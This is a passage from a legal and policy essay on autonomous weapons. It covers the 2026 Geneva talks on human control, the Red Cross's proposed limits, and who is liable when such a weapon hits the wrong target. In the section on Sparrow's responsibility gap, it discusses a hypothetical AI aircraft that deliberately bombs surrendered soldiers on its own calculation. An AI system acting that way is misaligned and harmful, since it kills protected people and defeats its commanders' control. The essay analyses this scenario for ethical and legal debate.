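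It is also unclear how a test based on capability fits with an exception based on what people chose. Suppose the armed car can carry out all six commands and its operator tells it to strike one particular building. The car can select targets, but on this trip a person has selected the target. If capability decides, the rules apply to the car even when somebody is steering it and firing the gun by radio. If the operator's choice decides, the rules can apply to the same car on one trip and not on the next. Capability is the better test for rules on weapons reviews, because a review takes place before anybody has given a command. For limits on a particular attack, the operator's choice makes more sense as the test.

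### From meaningful control to appropriate control

Campaigners demand meaningful human control, but people disagree about what makes control meaningful. ICRC (2018), a post on the Red Cross's blog, lists "effective" control and "appropriate human involvement" among the other names for the minimum human control that the Red Cross believes existing law requires. On a strict reading, a person must approve each attack or at least be able to stop it. Horowitz and Scharre's looser view requires only that a person understand the weapon and its surroundings before launch. Launching a Harpy could easily pass the looser test, but it fails the strict one.

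The December draft instead calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", whose purpose is compliance with international law. A crew on the open sea might need to do less to meet this standard than one in a city. This is sensible, but the phrase by itself is about as vague as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Only the measures listed after it would give a firm basis for calling an order inappropriate.

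In September the phrase became "control and human judgement". According to OhmyNews, the United States led the effort to put control first, with support from Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted to keep judgement first. Egypt's delegate argued that control is meaningful only if backed by judgement, and that the new word order might let a state claim compliance just by fitting a machine with a safety device.

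A court would probably not make much of the word order, which matters less than a sentence that Ireland and Norway got into the report after pressing for it for days. That sentence begins "Regardless of how control is exercised, human beings need to exercise judgement", and requires people to determine which measures the law of war makes necessary and to carry them out. A commander who installs a stop button but never considers when anyone should press it would not meet this requirement. But the sentence doesn't specify when people must exercise judgement, so a commander could do so weeks before an attack.

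Turkey put on record its view that the text's references to control and judgement create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct human control. It also understood every "must" in the text as reflecting a state's existing duties. If other states read the text the same way, it would change very little about how they use these weapons.

### What the December draft would require in a command

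The draft's measures for keeping control are much more practical than the phrase itself. The table applies them to command E.

| Measure | What command E would need |
|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | A commander who has checked what else in the district could match |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Military trucks, the district, two hours and a maximum number of strikes |
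| No significant change to the mission by the system itself | No search of the next district if this one is empty |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism that disarms or destroys the weapon | A stop signal, or a timer that disarms the car |
| A defined perimeter and only military objects | A boundary the car can't cross, and no civilian lorries |

Command E already contains most of this, but it does not set a maximum number of strikes. A maximum limits the total harm but does not make each strike more likely to be right. In the earlier example of 5 enemy trucks among 2,000 civilian vehicles, a limit of five strikes would cut the expected number of wrong strikes from 20 to about four, but about 80% of strikes would still be wrong.

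Command F, which tells the car only to stop supplies from reaching a bridge, would fail the test in nearly every row of the table. It would also fall under a separate prohibition on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, because the operator can't predict what the car will treat as supplies.

The measures also have gaps. The draft sets no maximum for any of the four limits, so a weapon operating for nine hours over a province could comply if the commander could anticipate its effects. States "should" rather than "must" take the measures. The deactivation rule accepts either a human stop command or self-deactivation, probably because jamming can cut off any stop signal. A drone that disarms itself after an hour would comply, even if nobody could stop it before then.

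The word "significantly" could also cause disagreement. An engineer, for example, might think the unapproved detour in Hepworth et al.'s evacuation vignette was insignificant, while a commander might not. Turkey understood a similar clause in the September report to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits a human has already authorised. That seems reasonable for navigation, but self-protection could include shooting at something nobody had listed as a target.

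### What the states took out

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. Some of the deleted wording was in the December draft, and some appeared only in later drafts.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only military objects (December) | Gone by July 2026 |
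| Unlawful weapons | States refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them (December) | Deleted in September |
| Design and development | The rules apply to both (December) | References deleted in September |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations (December) | Deleted in September |
| Reliability | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation (July) | Deleted in September |

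The loss of predictability and reliability matters most for a command like E, because a commander who can't predict how the software will behave can't choose a sensible area or time limit. The report keeps part of the idea by calling for people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Traceability matters after the weapon is used, when investigators need a record of what the sensors detected.

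Deleting references to design and development shifts attention to the soldier who uses the weapon. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had not written the system's overly broad target profile. A rule covering only use would have applied to what the crew did in one minute, but not to the programmers' years of work on the system.

In den Bosch said he removed the clause on unlawful weapons because states couldn't agree whether it should use "must" or "should", according to OhmyNews. Germany, Austria, Ireland, Chile, New Zealand, Belgium and Brazil stated their regret for the record. South Korea had wanted exceptions for research, training and developing countermeasures. The December draft already let states keep a minimum number of unlawful weapons for training and countermeasures, so the dispute over those two exceptions was partly about how wide they should be.

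Human Rights Watch also objects that the text now refers only to international humanitarian law instead of all international law. The change probably matters less than it seems to, because the convention is about armed conflict anyway. When in den Bosch presented the report a week later, he described its standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That wording could include some human rights law.

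### The Red Cross would ban people as targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but considered it incomplete. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for two missing rules.

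The rule on people would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as any target profile that represents a person. An order to strike anyone carrying a rifle in a valley would be unlawful even if the valley contained only enemy soldiers. An order to strike tanks there could be lawful, even though it would kill their crews, because the tanks rather than the people inside would trigger the weapon.

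There are practical reasons for that distinction, even though a soldier is no better off for dying inside a tank. A tank remains a military object whoever is near it, but a person may be a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender, and sensors can't reliably detect the difference. The Red Cross finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which weapons that target people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire them. The rule might make it harder for an army to defend a fenced minefield or an isolated post, where nearly everyone who approaches at night could be a lawful target. Even there, a person could approve each shot if the communications link held.

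The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A tank will still be a military object when the weapon arrives, but some objects are lawful targets only because of their location, purpose or current use, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. If someone approves a strike while soldiers are aboard, the weapon could hit the bus after civilians have replaced them.

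Under this rule, the car given the order about the bridge could search for army fuel tankers but not for civilian lorries carrying fuel to the brigade. The enemy could exploit the rule by moving all its fuel in civilian lorries. A person could still select one of those lorries and send a weapon to it, because the rule restricts only weapons that select their own targets. The army would act more slowly and might miss some opportunities when the enemy jams its radio links, but it wouldn't rely on software to work out what is inside a lorry. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature still doesn't settle whether an attack is proportionate, because a tank may be parked next to a school.

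In SIPRI (2020), the Red Cross and the Stockholm peace institute worked out practical limits for weapons that remain lawful. The study covers who should exercise control over what, when and how, and it groups the measures into three types. Controls on the weapon include limits on target types, area and duration, and a mechanism that disarms it. Commanders control the surroundings by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out with barriers and warnings. Human supervision means that somebody can follow what the weapon does and intervene.

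Considering the surroundings is useful because arguments about the human in the loop tend to ignore them. Safe corridors for friendly aircraft might have done more to prevent the Patriot shootdowns than another approval button. But this works only where the commander can control the surroundings. A commander can easily close a road through their own base but usually can't close one behind enemy lines, and a leaflet telling people to stay indoors may not reach everyone.

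The measures can also at least partly make up for each other. If jamming rules out supervision, a commander can shorten the search or choose an emptier area. This makes the study's approach flexible, but it leaves the commander to judge how much of one measure is needed to make up for less of another. That judgment depends on the location, since ten minutes without a link may be safe at sea but reckless near a market.

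### Five levels of control and a strict default

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini start from the human's role instead of the target. Their 2019 working paper ranks five levels of control. The table illustrates the levels with the armed car.

| Level | Division of the task | The car outside the house |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human chooses the target and starts the attack | The operator finds a truck on the screen and fires |
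| 2 | Software lists targets and a human chooses among them | The screen marks three trucks and the operator picks one |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it | The screen marks one truck and waits |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | The gun fires in ten seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no human involvement | The gun fires |

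The ranking is similar to Haider and Catarrasi's, but it treats choosing from a list and approving a single suggestion as separate levels. An operator who compares three trucks may notice that one is an ambulance, while an operator who sees one truck and a prompt to approve it has less reason to look for a problem. The difference would shrink if the software always listed the option it recommends first and the operator always picked it.

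By default, states would have to apply the stricter levels to every weapon, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. They could allow less control only for exceptions listed in an international agreement. A government that wanted to use software at level 4 would first have to persuade other governments, rather than leave them to prove the weapon dangerous.

The paper rejects the Dutch approach, which leaves a weapon unrestrained after deployment, as deeply problematic, especially where there are civilians. It also rejects a single strict procedure for all weapons, because milder control may be enough for defence against incoming rockets and some weapons in very limited surroundings. These criticisms make a good case for a default with exceptions. There is usually time for somebody to study a list when a car is hunting trucks, but not when a system must stop a rocket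 within seconds.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three jobs: to catch errors before they lead to unlawful attacks, to be accountable for an attack, and to make the moral decision about another person's life. The third job rests on human dignity. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, by the same two writers, argues that only humans should make decisions affecting people's life, body and property. If a machine makes them, the victim cannot appeal to the humanity they share with the person on the other side.

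Critics can reply that the victim of an artillery shell has no such chance either, since the gunner may be 20 kilometres away and never see anyone. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a human still decided to fire at that place, whereas nobody decided to attack the particular person whom software picked out of a crowd. That answer works well for a weapon that searches a town for people, but less well for a Harpy crew with photographs of three radar sites, because the crew has decided to attack all three.

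The Patriot system would seem to qualify for an exception as a defence against missiles, yet it shot down aircraft that it misidentified as missiles. An exception for a type of target also covers anything the software misclassifies as that type, so a careful exception would limit where the system is used and what other traffic is nearby. Even a strike that satisfies level 1 can go terribly wrong, as the Belgrade bombing did, because the levels describe who selects the target, not how good that person's information is.

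The default is also stricter than the Red Cross's rules in one respect. An order to strike any tank in an empty stretch of desert within ten minutes would be at level 4 or 5, so it would need an exception. The Red Cross would probably allow it, since tanks are military by nature and the commander has limited the area and time. Its approach seems better here, because a person who approves each grey shape on a poor screen may add very little. For trucks in a city, Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is safer, because a person has to check the software's guess before the strike.

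### New rules or existing law

Russia argued before the November conference that international humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons and that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions. It said the weapons could reduce harm, human control was important, and each state should choose its own forms of control. Supporters of this position are right that existing law already forbids the worst commands, such as ordering a weapon with unreliable software to strike every truck in a busy city.

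But existing law leaves some questions open. Jensen and the Red Cross disagree about whether a human must personally make the legal checks before an attack, and both can cite the same article in support. If each state chooses its own form of control, as Russia wants, one army may require a person to approve every strike while another accepts an order a commander signed a month earlier. Austria warned against such a "myriad of national approaches".

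*Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, makes a more philosophical objection to special rules. It argues that because people write the software that determines when a weapon attacks and how it reacts to its surroundings, the weapon's behaviour, apart from malfunctions, is an exercise of human control even if nobody is watching. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines that a weapon forms its own wishes, but it is nearly useless as a standard because every programmed weapon would meet it. The Patriot's programmers determined how it classified missiles, but none of them decided to shoot down a British aircraft. If software learns from examples, its makers may not even know which features it uses to recognise a truck.

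Supporters of binding rules also point to the spread of the technology. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls on states to act before armies come to depend on these weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups could easily buy or even build some of them, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A treaty that banned transfers could make the weapons harder to buy, though it wouldn't stop a criminal from building one at home. The clause on transfers was among those dropped in September.

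The evidence of present harm from autonomous weapons is easy to overstate. Mother Jones cites a UN report that attributes more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes, including some by semi-autonomous drones. The figure doesn't show how many of these casualties came from strikes in which software selected the target, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover drones that a pilot steers to the target.

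The best case for a treaty is that it could set specific limits that existing law lacks, such as the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. An army, or an inspector with access to the software, can check whether a target profile represents a person. A treaty that only required appropriate control would bind governments to a duty that each could define for itself.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

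The convention's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the November 2026 conference had to decide what to do with the group's report. Seven states (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Their timetable had 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end.

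By September, 76 states had backed negotiations on the basis of the group's work, including a majority of the convention's members (70 of 128). On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution that the Red Cross described as a call "to negotiate an instrument". At least 35 of those countries must be outside the convention. A country could also support talks on an instrument without wanting it to be binding, so the vote count may overstate support for a treaty.

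The conference ran from 16 November until early on the 21st. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules, and that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Under the consensus rule, any one of the three could have blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The parties agreed instead on a two-year mandate for a group of governmental experts to develop an instrument. The group can also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. The conference's Swiss president called this an agreement to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument". The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But the seven states had demanded a binding instrument, and the mandate leaves that question open. It also drops the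 draft protocol that Schialer had proposed as the goal.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts may now draft a complete text, which they could not do before, but they could spend two years on it and end up with recommendations that states are free to ignore.

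The states that want a treaty could also negotiate one in a forum where no single government can block it. States did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after the convention had produced only partial restrictions. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined that treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons that they did not join could include all the Red Cross's limits, but it would not bind three of the armies most likely to use the weapons. Russia has said that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive.

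## Who is legally responsible when the wrong target is hit

States have not agreed on special rules for autonomous weapons, so if an armed car destroyed a family's house, lawyers would have to use existing law. They could seek compensation from the state or prosecute an individual. The claim against the state depends on whether its forces broke the law of war. A prosecution also depends on what the accused did and knew, which is usually much harder to prove.

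### The state answers for its forces

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". A state that violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions must pay compensation "if the case demands". The claimant doesn't have to identify the guilty soldier, and the state can't escape responsibility by showing that the soldier disobeyed orders.

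The state shouldn't gain much from arguing that a car is not a person, because it answers for the soldier who activated the car, the officer who ordered its use and the officials who bought it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the parties to the Geneva weapons convention affirmed in 2019 that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The paper adds that each state in a coalition answers for its own forces. If one ally's drone supplied the wrong position and another ally's car struck it, the victim's family might have to establish which army had broken a rule.

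The claimant must show that the state broke a legal rule, and the destruction of the wrong house does not always prove this. Lawyers generally judge an attack by what the attacker could reasonably have believed at the time, so a state can argue that a reasonable mistake breaks no rule. How far this defence goes is contested. The claimant has a better argument under the duty to take precautions, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target. If a newer map was available and nobody opened it, the state has probably broken that duty, even if the operator sincerely trusted the old one. The state may owe nothing if the army made every feasible check and still hit the wrong house.

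Victims can find it hard to bring even a good claim, because governments usually settle these claims with each other and national courts have often turned individuals away. A state may also pay without accepting liability, as the United States did after the embassy bombing.

### What a court must prove against a person

Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists war crimes. The two most relevant here are intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects, and intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage.

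Article 25 of the Rome Statute lists ways a person can take part in a crime, such as committing it, ordering it or assisting with it. An operator who activates the car and a commander who orders its use can therefore each be guilty through their own acts. But the International Criminal Court mostly deals with crimes committed by citizens of its member states or on their territory, and the United States, Russia and Israel are not members.

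Article 30 adds the mental element, the state of mind that a crime requires. Suppose that the car hits a bus during a search for army trucks. The operator's state of mind could be any of the following:

- **Intent:** the operator wanted the car to hit the bus.
- **Knowledge:** the operator wanted only trucks, but was aware that the car would hit civilian vehicles too.
- **Recklessness:** the operator was aware of a serious, unjustified risk to civilian vehicles and sent the car anyway.
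- **Negligence:** the operator never thought about civilian vehicles, although a careful operator would have.

Unless another rule provides otherwise, article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A consequence counts as intended if the person is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which ICC judges have read as virtual certainty. Recklessness and negligence are normally not enough.

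The Yugoslavia tribunal was less demanding. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, it held that attacking civilians recklessly, though not merely negligently, could count as attacking them wilfully. In the Croatian commander Tihomir Blaškić's case, it held that a person who gives an order can be guilty if aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone will commit a crime in carrying it out. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on which court hears it and under which law.

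The law professor Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that an honest mistake rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness. A soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for an enemy tank and attacks it has not committed a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. The soldier's army may still punish the carelessness under its disciplinary rules.

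### When an error rate becomes knowledge

The soldier in Heller's example has a mistaken belief about one vehicle. An operator who sends the car to hunt trucks in a district may have no belief about the bus it later hits, and so can't claim to have mistaken the bus for a truck. The operator's responsibility then depends on what they believed about the software and the traffic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests show the car mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for army trucks, and that the operator knows this. If the errors are independent, f is the error rate and C is the number of civilian vehicles the car examines, then

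chance of at least one wrong strike = 1 − (1 − f)^C.

| Civilian vehicles | Wrong strikes on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 500 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 2,000 | 20 | Over 99.9999% |

The error rate is 1% in every case, but the operator's likely state of mind changes with the number of civilian vehicles. With 3, an operator who knows the figures accepts a small risk, which may be reasonable. With 50, the risk is serious, and taking it without a good reason looks like recklessness. Recklessness might have been enough for the Yugoslavia tribunal but normally would not be for the ICC. With 500 or 2,000, the operator is close to the certainty that the ICC requires. The operator can be this certain without knowing which bus the car will hit, just as someone who leaves a bomb in a market can be nearly certain that people will die without knowing who.

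This gives a commander a bad incentive not to have the traffic counted. An officer who never asks can claim to have been merely careless, whereas a count may give the officer the knowledge that a prosecutor needs to prove. A judge might not believe that an officer expected empty streets in a city at noon, but the excuse would be more plausible on an unfamiliar country road.

Even if the operator knew that the car would hit civilians, that doesn't settle which crime they committed. A prosecutor could treat the two-hour search as a single attack on army trucks and the wrong strikes as incidental harm, which would be a crime only if it were clearly excessive. Twenty wrong strikes for four or five correct ones might well meet that test, but one wrong strike for nine correct ones might not. However, "incidental" usually describes harm to people near a target, and here the car aimed at the bus.

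Alternatively, the prosecutor could treat the strike on the bus as a separate attack and accuse the operator of directing it at civilians. The operator would answer that the command was to attack army trucks. Treating the whole search as a single attack seems better, because one human decision launched it, but neither reading fits easily.

A general who approves 1,000 searches over a war, each with a 3% chance of a wrong strike, should expect about 30 wrong strikes and can be virtually certain of at least some. That near-certainty can't be a crime by itself, since a general who approves 1,000 air strikes by human pilots can be just as certain of some mistakes. The harm has to be weighed against the military advantage.

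Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, give a simpler answer for the worst cases. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so has a commander who ordered it. This is convincing for a car that can't tell a bus from a truck, but less clear for one that correctly identifies 99% of civilian vehicles. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so an ICC prosecutor would need to prove one of the crimes listed in article 8.

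### Why the car is not a subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. The prosecutor must show that the commander knew of the crimes or "should have known", and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. The Yugoslavia tribunal required slightly more of prosecutors, who had to show that the commander at least had information that gave a reason to inquire.

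Heller reports that nearly all scholars reject counting the car among the commander's forces. A machine has no intent or knowledge of the kind that a crime requires, and a commander can't punish it. If the car did count, the prosecutor would only have to prove negligence.

Article 28 therefore applies only if a human subordinate committed a crime. If an operator sends the car into a market to kill shoppers, a commander who ignored the warning signs may be guilty too. If the operator sends it there carelessly, the operator has committed no crime under the Rome Statute, so the commander is not guilty under article 28, however careless the commander was.

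To convict a commander for a subordinate's crime, prosecutors must prove that a subordinate was guilty, but they don't always have to name that person. In its 2006 judgment against Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under his control. Heller infers that a commander could be guilty even if nobody could establish which operator or programmer was to blame. But the tribunal acquitted Orić on appeal in 2008, partly because the trial judges had not properly established a subordinate's guilt.

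In *Command Responsibility* (2021), US Army lawyer Matthew Miller uses the legal doctrine of that name to define meaningful human control. He argues that commanders control the operation as a whole and have never controlled every pull of a trigger, so a weapon is under meaningful control if it allows them to command responsibly. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, restrict at least where and when it operates, and investigate it when it does something unexpected.

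His example is a weapon that hunts tanks and raises false alarms slightly more often than a human would. Its commander could keep it on stretches of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light and set up roadblocks. Near a town, the commander might add no-fire areas or require human supervision, and would have to decide in advance whether the weapon should continue if jamming cut the link.

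Matthew Miller also answers the objection that nobody is liable for an unforeseeable error. He says this can be true only the first time the error happens. After that, the commander must have someone investigate, and may be criminally liable for continuing to use the weapon as if nothing had happened. If the software is too opaque for anyone to find the cause, the commander may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

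This is a sensible rule for running an army, but it is too optimistic as an account of criminal law. A second error may be foreseeable without being virtually certain, and Heller is right that command responsibility needs an underlying crime. It is also unclear what counts as the same error. If the car mistakes a bus for a truck in May and an ambulance for a truck in June, its commander could call both errors unforeseen, but an investigator who found that the software reacts to any large vehicle with a canvas roof would treat them as one fault.

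### The people who built the car

Schmitt and Thurnher call the idea that designers might be guilty of war crimes "spurious", unless the designers built the system specifically to commit such crimes. In their view, only people who knowingly use the weapon, and their superiors, can be liable.

Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about this weakness, but the programmer who had tested the software did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

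That conviction would be difficult. Aiding normally requires that someone else committed a crime, and the officer in this example is innocent. The ICC also requires that the programmer helped "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, and a programmer who hides a fault to meet a deadline has no such purpose. Under Article 25, a person can be convicted of committing a crime through someone who is innocent, but the prosecutor would still have to prove the programmer's intent. The case in Heller's example would be stronger against a programmer who expected the killings than against one who kept quiet about a risk.

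A maker's state of mind matters less in civil law. Blycha and colleagues argue that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it comes about. On that view, a maker who knows that its software sometimes misidentifies vehicles can't defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted it would misidentify a particular bus.

In the United States, however, makers of military equipment have strong defences. A contractor can usually avoid liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. In 1992 an American appeals court also rejected claims by relatives of people killed on Iran Air flight 655, which a US cruiser shot down in 1988. The relatives had sued both the government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system.

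A new case may show how courts treat AI developers. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. According to Blycha and colleagues, the suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models. The suit doesn't concern weapons, and these are only allegations, but a ruling on what the company should have done once it knew of the danger could influence later claims against makers of military software.

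### Five errors by the car

In every case in the table, nobody wanted to harm civilians. In the first three cases, the operator sends the car to strike a building. In the last two, the car searches an area for army trucks. "Contested" marks entries on which lawyers could reasonably disagree.

| Error | State | Operator and commander | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped address | Compensation if a feasible check was missing | Discipline for carelessness, but no war crime | Damages if confusing controls caused the slip (contested) |
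| Old map | Compensation if a newer map was available | No war crime if they trusted the map; contested if they knew it was unreliable | Damages if it supplied the map and hid its age (contested) |
| Civilians moved in after the order | Compensation if somebody could have found out in time; otherwise contested | No war crime, unless they learned of the civilians and could have stopped the car | Damages if the stop control failed (contested) |
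| Bus taken for a truck | Compensation if testing or precautions were poor; otherwise contested | No war crime for an unforeseen error; contested after repeated errors | Damages for a fault it knew of and hid (contested) |
| Order so wide that civilian deaths were foreseeable | Compensation | War crime if they knew the harm would be clearly excessive; contested if they knew only of a risk | Probably nothing if it disclosed the error rate |

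An operator who types 14 instead of 41 in an address has made an honest mistake about the target. It is more useful to ask whether the officers who designed the procedure could have prevented it. If the car accepted any number without showing the operator a picture of the building, a second check was probably feasible. The state has a much better defence if two people compared the address with a photograph and both missed the error.

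In the old-map example, criminal responsibility depends on who knew that the city had changed its house numbers. An operator who had heard about the change and sent the car anyway took a conscious risk. The Yugoslavia tribunal's standard might cover that, but the ICC's would not unless the operator was virtually certain that the car would reach the wrong house. If only a clerk in the mapping office knew, the operator isn't guilty of anything, and the clerk was probably negligent at most. In either case, the state is still responsible for the actions of both.

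Heller gives a close parallel to the case of the civilians who moved in. A soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot, believing that only a few civilians are there, but dozens more arrive while the missile is in flight. The soldier has committed no war crime. The car, however, may drive for hours, so its operator has much more reason to expect changes and may also have a camera and a working stop button. An operator who sees children in the garden and lets the car continue is no longer acting by mistake, but knowingly attacking civilians.

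When the car mistakes a bus for a truck, investigators need to know how often it had made that mistake before. They can learn this only from test results and logs, and a car that explodes may destroy its records unless it has already transmitted them. In September the states in Geneva deleted the clause that called for traceable weapons. Without records, it is very hard for a prosecutor to prove what the operator knew, or for a victim's family to prove that the testing was poor.

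Prosecutors have the strongest case when the order was too broad, because the error lies in the command itself. They can use the order, the known error rate and the traffic in the area to show what the commander must have expected, without explaining why the software chose a particular bus. But if the commander knew neither the error rate nor the traffic, they may be able to prove only negligence.

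### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In most of these cases the state may have to pay, but no individual has committed a war crime. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that something worse would happen with more advanced weapons. He imagines an aircraft, run by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

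1. Fighting a war justly requires that we can fairly hold somebody responsible for the deaths in it.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its makers and users neither determine nor reliably predict.
3. We can't fairly blame the programmers for those choices if they disclosed the risk or could not have foreseen the outcome.
4. We can't fairly blame the commanding officer for choices that the officer did not control.
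5. We can't blame the machine, because we can't punish it.
6. Nobody is left, so using such a weapon is unethical.

Sparrow defends the opening premise partly as a matter of respect. He says that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody answers for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also makes the practical argument that armies will behave much worse if nobody can prosecute war crimes. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible.

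The premise about autonomy greatly limits Sparrow's argument. He concedes that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray, so his argument doesn't cover a Harpy or a car that hunts trucks. Heller argues that even advanced weapons don't decide anything, because they carry out rules that people programmed into them. That describes a radar profile well, but it describes software that has learned from examples less well.

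Sparrow thinks future weapons may be in the same position as child soldiers, who can make decisions but can't bear full responsibility for them, and whom commanders don't fully control. This comparison is better than his comparison of programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. Weapons, unlike children, are designed, tested and sold to armies. Sparrow adds that we could punish a machine only if it could really suffer. We would then have to care about its death as we do about a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines instead of soldiers.

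Sparrow's premise about the commanding officer is the weakest. He agrees that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for stray shells because the officer accepted that risk. An officer who releases a machine known to be unpredictable also accepts a risk, arguably a larger one. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a playground is plainly to blame for releasing it, even though they don't control which child it bites. The officer could fairly be convicted of recklessly using a weapon that might kill prisoners, though not of choosing to kill them.

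This reply closes most of the moral gap but not the legal one, because the International Criminal Court does not normally punish recklessness. States could close much of the legal gap without banning autonomous weapons by making it a crime to use a weapon recklessly. Officers who took every reasonable care would remain innocent, as they should.

### Is the gap new?

Schmitt and Thurnher think somebody is responsible even when no human is involved at the moment of attack, because somebody always decides how to program a weapon and when to launch it. They are right, but identifying the person who launched the weapon is not enough, because a court must also establish what that person knew. Measurements of human contribution to automated systems suggest that an operator may be easy to identify and still have had very little influence on the result.

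Heller's argument is stronger because he admits that an autonomous weapon will sometimes kill civilians in a way that nobody intended or foresaw, and that nobody will be guilty. A human soldier who shoots a child after mistaking a stuffed animal for a grenade isn't guilty of a war crime either. Critics would therefore have to show that autonomous weapons cause such unpunishable errors more often than soldiers do.

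He also plays down the problem of "many hands", in which programmers, officers and officials can all blame each other. He argues that when more people are involved, it is more likely that one of them knew of the danger. He finds only one narrow gap in command responsibility that is specific to these weapons. It arises if a human is guilty, nobody can identify that person, and the person's group is outside any military or civilian chain of command.

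Heller is right that the case for a ban must compare machines with human soldiers, and that human soldiers are a poor ideal. However, he mostly compares one error with another, and software can repeat the same error across many machines. A tired soldier may mistake a bus for a truck while the soldier in the next street does not, but 200 cars running the same software may all make that mistake on the same afternoon, before anyone has had a chance to learn from it.

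Replacing soldiers with machines could also lead to fewer killings out of anger or revenge, which courts can punish, and more accidental deaths, which they often can't. The number of wrongful deaths might fall while the share for which nobody is guilty rises. Someone who cares mainly about saving lives would accept that, but Sparrow's argument from respect gives some reason to hesitate.

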